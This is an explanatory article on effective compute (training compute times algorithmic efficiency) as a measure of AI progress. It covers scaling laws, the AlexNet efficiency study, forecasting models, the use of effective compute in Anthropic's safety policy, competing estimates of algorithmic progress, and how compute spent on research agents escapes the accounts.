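# Effective compute as a measure of AI progress, and how research agents complicate it

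## Training compute, algorithms and the uses of a lab's chips

Effective compute measures progress in artificial intelligence by multiplying the computing used to train a model by the efficiency of the methods behind it. This lets forecasters put better chips and better methods on one scale, whereas the amount of computing alone doesn't account for better methods. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. It does much better on a broad test of knowledge than OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, although the two took about the same amount of computing to train. The newer model therefore has more effective compute.

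However, effective compute describes a finished model, and two companies with equal models can have very different prospects. Suppose that two labs, North and South, own the same number of chips and have just released equally good models with equal effective compute. North runs ten times as many research agents as South. These are programs built on a language model that write code, start tests and read the results with limited supervision. A year later, North may be well ahead because its agents helped find better training methods. It may also have wasted chips on the agents, if other work would have taught it more.

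Forecasters could ignore the difference while agents did little research, but that changed during 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's typical researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

### Counting the arithmetic

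Training compute (T) is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total computation in a job, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rule of thumb turns the two into a total:

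T ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, at roughly twice that cost, which makes 4 more. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If it reaches 40% of that in practice, a thousand such chips would finish the job in about nine days.

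The rule is approximate. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N should include only the parameters used. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, also takes compute to generate the attempts.

Running a trained model skips the backward step, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. If a lab's agents process three times as many tokens as their model was trained on, they use as much compute as the training run did, but none of it counts toward T.

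### Scaling laws, logarithmic axes and elasticity

Developers spend so much on training because the results are fairly predictable. A scaling law is a regularity, found by experiment, that links a model's size, data or training compute to its loss, a number for how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In outline:

loss = floor + k / Tᵇ

The floor is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Researchers fit k and b to the results of many training runs. If b is 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and the next factor of ten removes about a fifth of what remains. Each step therefore takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by a little less.

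Charts of AI progress almost always have logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The steps from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP and from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ are the same length because each is one order of magnitude. Plotting the loss above the floor on a logarithmic axis as well turns the scaling law into a straight line, which a lab can fit to cheap small models and extend, with some risk, to an expensive large one. Logarithms also turn products into sums, so a tenfold gain from chips and a tenfold gain from methods appear as two equal steps that add up to a hundredfold gain.

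Epoch AI plots capability against training compute (T) as a rising line. An innovation, such as better filtering of the training data, shifts the line to the left because the new method reaches every level of capability with less compute. The size of the shift is the gain in algorithmic efficiency (A), and effective compute is A times T. This assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, which Epoch AI calls an oversimplification.

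Economists call the slope of a line on logarithmic axes an elasticity. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. In the example above, 1% more training compute lowers the loss above the floor by about 0.1%, so the elasticity is −0.1.

Elasticities are convenient because they multiply along a chain of effects. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes a model 0.5% more capable, and a 1% more capable model makes research 0.6% more productive, then 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises research productivity by 0.3%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses chains like this to describe AI-driven research. It also warns that elasticities can change. If agents speed up some parts of research and leave others to people, the slow parts come to limit overall progress, and further improvements in the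 models raise research productivity by less.

### Four uses for the same chips

A lab can use its chips in four ways. Final training produces a model for release, and only this use counts towards that model's T. Experimental compute (E) is used to test research ideas, through small runs that compare two methods, larger trials, and models that nobody outside the lab will use. Research-agent compute (K) runs existing models inside the lab as agents that do research and engineering. The remaining chips run models for customers.

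Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the first three uses of a lab's chips because each affects progress differently. Training compute directly raises the capability of the next model. Experiments and research agents raise capability only by improving the methods, so their effect comes later. Serving customers brings in revenue, which pays for more chips for all of these uses.

When an agent writes the code for an experiment and starts it, the tokens the agent produces belong to K, and the training run it launches belongs to E. The practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are part of its training, even though they look like ordinary use.

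A lab can also reassign chips quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2% within a week. Other models took up about 85% of that reduction. These shifts all took place within reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence of how easily a lab could move chips from serving customers to running agents, but they do suggest that a lab soon finds another use for idle chips.

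OpenAI also reports that its researchers keep agents running throughout the day, often several at once, and that an agent can start subagents. In January 2026 most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. That work has grown since, and agents' work monitoring training runs and giving technical help has also grown noticeably. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

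Over the previous six months, the agents had also needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's figures from November, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), show that results still varied widely by type of task. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

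All this uses a lot of computing. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use by November at up to $23,000 a day. The August figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so they are a rough guide to the number of chips involved.

The 3.1 agent-workdays need similar care because they measure running time, not work done. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the AI evaluation organisation METR keeps up to date, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An hour of agent time may therefore produce work that would take a person several hours, or none if the attempt fails.

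### Measuring what a model can do

Judging whether North's and South's models are equally good requires a measure of their capability (C). A single benchmark, or standard test, is useful only for a limited time, because Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. Epoch AI works out which benchmarks are harder by comparing the scores of models that have taken several of them, and a model gets a higher index score by doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

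The zero on this scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but "1% more ECI" means nothing. An elasticity compares two percentage changes, so Cunningham and colleagues instead ask by what percentage research productivity rises when the index rises by one point. The index also shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks behind it. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and a model that excels in one narrow field may get a low score.

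METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by how long tasks take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as the length of task, timed on human experts, that a model completes with 50% success. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs the model on the same ones, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

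A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, and not how long the agent works. An agent might finish such a task in a fraction of the time or work for much longer on another. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than a lab's own engineers would be on familiar code.

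In early 2025 the best models had horizons of under two hours. By May 2026 METR had warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Those tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires a model to read a computer screen. The tasks' bias toward software matters less for judging research agents, since much of their work is code.

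A more awkward problem is that multiplying the time horizon by a given factor adds more difficulty at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When the ECI came out, five points on it corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If Fithian is right, that relationship is unlikely to hold across the whole range of horizons.

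In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities that matter most for research agents as getting harder to measure even as they improve. Historically, the error on a single time horizon had been about a factor of two in either direction. METR says comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise because models' results are correlated, but it still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

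## How effective compute is defined and calculated

Effective compute, A times T, equals the training compute that the methods of a reference date would have needed to produce an equally capable model. To see why, write f for the line of capability (C) against training compute (T) at the reference date, so that

C = f(T)

Suppose researchers then find methods that reach every level of capability with a tenth of the compute. A new model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train is as good as an old-style model that took 10²⁵, so anyone who wants to find its capability on the old line has to look up 10²⁵. In general, with algorithmic efficiency A,

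C = f(A × T)

At the reference date, A is 1, so effective compute equals T. Since log(A × T) = log A + log T, the line shifts left by log A on a logarithmic axis.

Forecasters can calculate effective compute by estimating A and T separately and multiplying them, or by measuring a model's capability and finding the compute at which the old line reaches that level. The second method doesn't require knowing how the developer improved its methods. However, it makes effective compute a restatement of the model's capability, so forecasters can't then use it to explain that capability.

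### The reference date

A figure in effective FLOP means little without its reference date. If efficiency triples every year, a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP relative to 2024 and 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP relative to 2023. Moving the reference date back a year triples the figure for every model but doesn't change the ratios between models, so growth rates don't depend on which date is used.

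OpenAI compares the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could do more in 2019 than in 2012. The comparison works less well over long periods. Inflation adjustments can use goods, such as bread, that people could already buy in 1950, but methods from long ago may be unable to reach a modern capability with any feasible amount of compute. The scaling line for the old methods then has to extend far beyond any model trained with them, and A becomes an enormous number with little evidence behind it. Choosing a recent reference date avoids most of this problem.

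### A worked example

If training compute grows fourfold each year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 each year. After three years, training compute has grown by a factor of 64, efficiency by a factor of 27 and effective compute by a factor of 1,728. These growth rates are round numbers for illustration, and estimates of efficiency growth in particular differ widely.

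Simple subtraction can't show how much of this growth is due to each factor, because the result depends on which grows first. Starting from one unit of effective compute, if training compute grows fourfold first, it adds 3 units, and threefold growth in efficiency then adds 8. If efficiency grows first, it adds 2 units and training compute then adds 9. On a logarithmic scale, each factor contributes the same amount in either order. Training compute contributes 0.60 orders of magnitude, or 56% of the total, and efficiency contributes 0.48, or 44%.

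Training compute can itself grow for two reasons:

T = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

FLOP per dollar is the price-performance of hardware, roughly the number of operations a chip performs over its working life divided by its cost. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the largest training run of that year would cost $61 million and that a dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which gives a total of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If price-performance improves 1.4 times a year in the example, spending has to grow about 2.9 times a year to make up the rest of the fourfold growth.

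| Source of growth | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 2.9 times | 0.46 | 42% |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.4 times | 0.15 | 14% |
| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | 3 times | 0.48 | 44% |
| Effective compute | 12 times | 1.08 | 100% |

(Rounding accounts for the small difference in the third column.)

### The AlexNet measurements

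Hernandez and Brown (2020), two researchers at OpenAI, made an influential early calculation of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They held accuracy fixed at the level of AlexNet, a 2012 network for classifying photographs that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks, and measured how much the training compute needed to reach it had fallen. Most AI papers at the time reported rising accuracy and ignored the compute used to achieve it.

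"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used AlexNet's performance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as its target. The correct label was among AlexNet's five best guesses 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of later networks, mostly from public code with its standard settings, and noted when each first matched that score. They calculated each network's compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the collection and the number of passes needed to match the score.

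AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. EfficientNet, a network from 2019, took about 6 × 10¹⁵, or 44 times less. The compute required had halved every 16 months, while Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistor density every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and about half the arithmetic in each pass. GoogLeNet, from 2014, used 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer passes that it took 4.3 times less compute overall.

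The 44-fold gain is sensitive to details of the calculation. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. They also changed how quickly the later networks adjusted their parameters during training. This made little difference to final accuracy, but it often raised the measured efficiency by two to four times because the networks reached AlexNet's level sooner. The choice of task matters even more. In English-to-French translation, a 2017 model matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. But a harder ImageNet target gave a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as the AlexNet target.

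Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the gain in efficiency by the growth in training compute. An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the largest AI training runs used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012. The best image network of 2018 was 25 times as efficient as AlexNet (the 44-fold gain came only in 2019). Together, these give a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for about a fifth of that rise. Moore's law would have contributed a factor of about 8 over the six years, or 13%. Larger budgets and the use of many more chips at once account for the remaining two thirds or so.

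Hernandez and Brown call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. It combines the 300,000 from the largest experiments of the period, such as systems that played Go, with the 25 from small image networks. They thought 25 was probably too low, because their method can track a capability only after somebody has achieved it and so leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. They guessed that a new capability might represent a further efficiency gain of 100 times or more.

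Hernandez and Brown's experiment also ran in the opposite direction from the definition. Effective compute is the amount of compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to match the models of 2018, but the experiment measured how little compute the methods of 2018 needed to match a model of 2012. The two comparisons agree if the newer methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, but they differ if that factor grows with scale. Testing the definition directly would mean training a 2012-style network with an enormous amount of compute, which nobody has reason to pay for. Researchers can instead extend a scaling law for the old methods, but they must then trust it far outside the range of the experiments.

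Counting FLOP also leaves out some savings. Hernandez and Brown cite a public contest in which the cost of training an image network to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. This 184-fold drop is far larger than the tenfold drop in FLOP they found for the same target over several years. Cheaper cloud services and better use of each chip's capacity lower the bill without changing the number of operations, so they count toward price-performance rather than A.

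### Forecasting with effective compute

Effective compute appeals to forecasters because it combines hardware, spending and algorithmic progress in one number. Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model is a simple example. It multiplies projected spending on the largest training run by hardware price-performance to get what Epoch AI calls physical FLOP. It then multiplies physical FLOP by projected algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP, with 2023 as the reference date. The model treats transformative AI as achieved when effective FLOP exceeds an estimated requirement. Transformative AI here means AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

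Epoch AI derived the requirement from a scaling law, estimating how much training a model would need before a human judge could no longer reliably tell its output from an expert's over roughly the length of a scientific manuscript. With the default settings, 57% of the simulations met the requirement by 2030, and the median date was 2029.

The inputs to this forecast are more doubtful than the multiplication. For the rate of algorithmic progress, Epoch AI started with an estimate for computer vision of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5 times, and adjusted it for other kinds of AI using a poll of its own staff. Another poll helped set the requirement. Epoch AI warned readers not to take the results as its overall view.

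The Direct Approach also assumes that spending and efficiency rise along their projected paths regardless of what AI can do by then. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of takeoff (2023) covers the transition from AI that can do a modest part of human work to AI that can do all of it. In this model, spending and efficiency depend on economic decisions and on AI's own contribution to research. Effective compute determines how much work AI can do, and that work affects how fast effective compute grows.

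Epoch AI later built a similar loop into a model of the whole economy, *GATE* (2025). It uses H for hardware efficiency, the FLOP per year that a dollar of chips provides, and S for software efficiency, which plays the part of A. A unit of effective compute costs 1 / (H × S) dollars, so doubling either one halves the price. Software efficiency grows according to

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

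where I is spending on software research and θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ governs how much extra spending helps. If λ is 0.5, doubling the budget speeds up growth by about 41% at first. If φ is positive, improvements get harder to find as S rises, and the budget has to keep growing to maintain the same pace. Hardware follows an equation of the same form.

H and S have the same effect on the price of new capacity, but only S affects chips that a company already owns. A better training method immediately makes all of those chips more productive, while a better chip design helps only if the company buys new ones. For a lab with a large stock of chips, doubling S is worth much more than doubling H.

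*GATE* applies effective compute to running models as well as training them, and these two senses of the term need separate treatment. It leaves out the supply and quality of data and assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. It also puts all software research into a single budget, I. A dollar spent on salaries therefore counts the same as a dollar spent on experiments or research agents, so the model can't represent the difference between North and South.

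### Effective compute in Anthropic's safety policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, promised to test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months. The tests were meant to flag a model while its effective compute was still one sixth of the dangerous level. With a test at every fourfold increase, a model just below that threshold at one test could reach at most two thirds of the dangerous level by the next.

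The policy measured effective compute from a model's performance. One suggested measure was the loss on a set of test text. This approach suited a safety rule because a fourfold rise in effective compute would trigger tests whether it came from more chips or better methods.

The scheme proved hard to apply. Anthropic had no good way to express improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting, as a multiple of compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) therefore called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of such improvements, whichever came first. The policy described effective compute as a fairly new concept and left room to replace it. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

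The fourfold trigger is no longer in force. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4 from July as the latest. In that version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the trigger appears only in the record of past changes. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges, without a fixed numerical threshold, to be significantly more capable.

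Effective compute still appears in the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is to double the rate of progress, which Anthropic explains with an example. If compute and efficiency each normally grow by a factor of 3 a year, effective compute normally grows by a factor of 9. Two years of progress in one year would be a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, because doubling the rate doubles the logarithm of the growth factor.

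Squaring makes the threshold very sensitive to the assumed baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 put normal growth at about 35 times a year, multiplying 4.2 for compute, 2.8 for algorithms and an informal estimate of 3 for improvements after the main training run. Doubling that rate means squaring the 35, which gave a threshold of roughly 1,000 times in a year. The 35 is about four times the 9 in the newer example, but the threshold is more than ten times as high, which is why a company would hesitate to base a commitment on the exact number. Because the 9 was only an illustration, the change doesn't show that Anthropic lowered its standard.

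On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

### Accounting shares and causes

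The policy also requires that automated research could plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than factors such as more staff or more compute. Splitting effective compute into A and T can't establish this, because the split only shows which factor rose, and one factor may have risen because of the other. In the worked example, efficiency accounted for 44% of growth, but it might not have kept tripling if training compute had stayed flat.

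Finding efficiency gains often takes compute. EfficientNet came partly from an automated search that tested many network designs. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run, as the definition of T requires. They therefore treated EfficientNet's advantage over the previous best network, a factor of about 1.8, entirely as an efficiency gain and left out the compute used for the search. The same omission occurs whenever a lab uses experimental compute (E) to discover a better method.

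Gains from better data can also depend on compute spent elsewhere. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT while taking 3% of the compute to train. DistilBERT looks about 33 times as efficient if only its own training compute is counted, but it couldn't have been made without first training BERT. Epoch AI also suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from using a few older inventions at larger scales, in which case rising T would cause part of the rise in A.

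Suppose that, in the worked example, half of each year's efficiency growth, in logarithms, happens only because labs have more compute than the year before. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year. Annual growth in effective compute would fall from a factor of 12 to 1.7, a loss of 78% in logarithms, even though compute accounted for only 56% of growth in the original calculation. The one-half share is invented, and its real value depends on how far researchers can make progress without larger experiments, which is much harder to measure than A or T.

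Efficiency improvements can also increase the compute used in training. However large its budget, a lab can only use as many chips on one training run as its methods can keep busy, and Hernandez and Brown note that this limit is partly a scientific question. Some of the growth in T that looks like the result of spending therefore depended on research. When training takes less compute, researchers can also run more experiments on the chips they have, which OpenAI likens to having more compute.

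Research agents use compute that the accounts also leave out. If North's agents discover a method that halves the compute needed for training, A doubles, but the compute that ran the agents (K) appears in neither factor. The accounts would look the same if South's human researchers had found the method without using any compute.

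## How fast algorithmic efficiency is rising

In the worked example, algorithmic efficiency (A) tripled every year, which is close to the best-known published estimate. Other estimates range from less than 2 times to about 60 times a year. Researchers have made these estimates in three ways: by tracking the least training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, by fitting a statistical model to many released models, and by training models with old and new methods side by side.

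### Holding capability fixed

Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study held capability fixed, and its halving time of 16 months means that A grew about 1.7 times a year.

The measured rate depends on the level of capability chosen as the target. Early methods could have reached an easy target with a little more compute but might have needed an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so later methods appear to save far more compute when the target is hard. Hernandez and Brown's two ImageNet targets happened to give similar rates, but Epoch AI, in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, found that such estimates can differ by about a factor of ten depending on the target.

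A statistical model that covers many levels at once avoids having to choose one. But Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that this approach needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### The 2024 estimate

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They started from a scaling law that treats the size of a model and the amount of its data separately:

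loss = floor + a / N^α + b / D^β

Here N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make every parameter and every token worth more each year, at steady rates g and h. After t years, N parameters do the work of N × e^(g × t) old ones, and D tokens do the work of D × e^(h × t). Putting these into the scaling law gives

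loss = floor + a / (N × e^(g × t))^α + b / (D × e^(h × t))^β

Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute is 6 × N × D × e^((g + h) × t). Algorithmic efficiency is therefore

A = e^((g + h) × t)

and its growth rate is simply g + h. In effect, the fit compares models of similar size and data from different years. If the later ones have lower losses, g and h come out higher.

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 published papers. Each model had been tested on at least one of three long-running text-prediction benchmarks, two of them based on Wikipedia articles. The equation needs each model's date, size and amount of training data, which were available for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each one predicted the loss of a model left out of the fit. Their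 preferred version sets the floor to zero because the data weren't enough to estimate it precisely.

In that version, A doubled every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means it grew by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written for governments, still gives a matching range of 2 to 6 times a year and attributes it to a 2024 study.

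Ho and colleagues also extended the trend over 2014 to 2023. By 2023, better methods had the same effect as a roughly 22,000-fold increase in compute, and training compute had grown about a million-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of that rise and efficiency for 42%.

The 22,000-fold total is now dated, and even in 2024 it was an extrapolation, since no comparison between models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Ho and colleagues warned that their results gave no compelling evidence that modern methods could make a tiny model match a huge one. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

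The equation assumes a steady rate, so Ho and colleagues tested for a change by splitting the data at each year from 2016 to 2020. Efficiency rose faster after every split, but the difference was large only for 2017. They didn't regard this as strong evidence that progress had sped up.

### Labs with unequal methods

In the equation, A depends only on the date, which means assuming that every lab in a given year has equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this false assumption could badly distort the result, because labs choose how much compute and data to use after learning how good their methods are.

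A lab with poor methods may make up for them by training on much more data. If its model ends up about as good as a rival's, the extra data appears to have had little effect. The fit then underestimates the effect of data and, because datasets grew throughout the period, overestimates the improvement from better methods. If the labs with the best methods also have the most data, the errors are reversed. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible.

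One comparison suggests that the error could be large. Researchers who hold methods fixed and vary only the data find a β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. The formula for the growth rate of data efficiency has β in its denominator, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would cut the growth of A from 2.7 times a year to about 12% a year.

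Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dates and dataset sizes. A true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when labs with better methods tended to use less data, and at 16.5% when they tended to use more. These estimates depend on how much he assumed labs to differ, so they show that the bias matters but not how big it is. Anson Ho has since called the objection potentially devastating.

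### Estimates from benchmarks and time horizons

Later estimates replaced the loss with broader measures of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then fitted a straight line:

C = k × log T + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three groups of models that differed in compute and little else. Each group had four models from Meta's Llama series. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points of capability. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by about 0.30 points a year. Each year's better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by 10^(0.30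 / 0.39), or about 6.

The weak point of this estimate is k. A smaller k means that the same increase in compute adds less capability, so better methods must explain more of the progress. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models implied that efficiency rose by a factor of 4 a year, while using the Llama 3.1 models implied a factor of 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates across the three groups of models ranged from 1 to 50.

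Ho and colleagues also estimated k from every model with a known amount of training compute, and got 3.5 times a year, with a much narrower interval of 2.6 to 4.8. That narrowness is misleading because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through all of them attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. Another regression, which estimated the effects of compute and time together, gave 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40.

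Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizons instead, as part of a model of what slower growth in compute would do to AI progress. With growth rates in logarithms, their calculation is

growth of A = (growth of time horizon / elasticity) − growth of T

One estimate of the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute is about 0.45. At that elasticity, a horizon that doubles every seven months, growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, requires about 14 times as much effective compute each year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the remaining factor of about 3.5 has to come from better methods.

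Their actual estimate was also 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. It has the advantage of including post-training, but its elasticity comes from only two groups of models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The calculation is also valid only if the elasticity is the same at short and long horizons, which is doubtful if, as Fithian found, making a task ten times longer is a much bigger step at some lengths than at others.

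### Catching up with the frontier

Suppose North trains the world's best model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later South matches it with 10²⁵. South's tenfold saving over that year is a catch-up rate. South knew the capability was possible, and it may have trained its model on the outputs of North's. North has neither advantage when it tries to build something better than any existing model. The frontier rate measures how much North's next model improves because of better methods, for a given amount of compute. Forecasts of the best models require the frontier rate, while the catch-up rate helps to estimate how soon a dangerous capability will spread to developers with fewer chips.

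Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, measured catch-up among models released between 2023 and 2025. He took capability scores from an index of ten benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each of a series of index scores, he drew a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model.

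The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores Scher trusted most fell about 60-fold. Declines for individual lines ranged from twofold a year, at a score of 50, to almost 30,000-fold, at a score of 45. The steepest line was based on six models released within seven months. Taking other evidence into account, Scher expected catch-up of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

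Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the 2025 benchmark paper with Ho, objected that Scher's results depended too much on Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes them easy to overtake. When Scher removed the two models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44. Shah accepted that his explanation was wrong but still thought the method was unreliable, because the results varied so much with choices that shouldn't matter.

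Shah also raised problems that a larger dataset wouldn't solve. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models achieve high scores partly by using more compute when they run, which isn't counted as training compute. He still gave a central forecast that the compute needed to match one leading model would fall 13-fold over the next year. He and Scher disagreed more about the evidence than about the speed of catch-up.

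Catch-up progress isn't necessarily faster than progress at the frontier. Scher notes that if extra compute improves frontier models very little, matching the gain from a better method could take an enormous amount of compute. But training on a stronger model's outputs helps only followers, so his figures are a poor guide to how fast A grows for the leading lab.

### Old and new methods side by side

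Retraining avoids Whitfill's objection because the researcher, not the lab, decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 by training small models with and without them. At that scale, the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 estimate.

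Some of the innovations save proportionally more compute in larger models, so Gundlach and colleagues also estimated the gain for large training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in total, or about 2.2 times a year. That figure relies on extrapolating from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³ FLOP. It excludes post-training and uses an estimate from earlier research for the contribution of better data.

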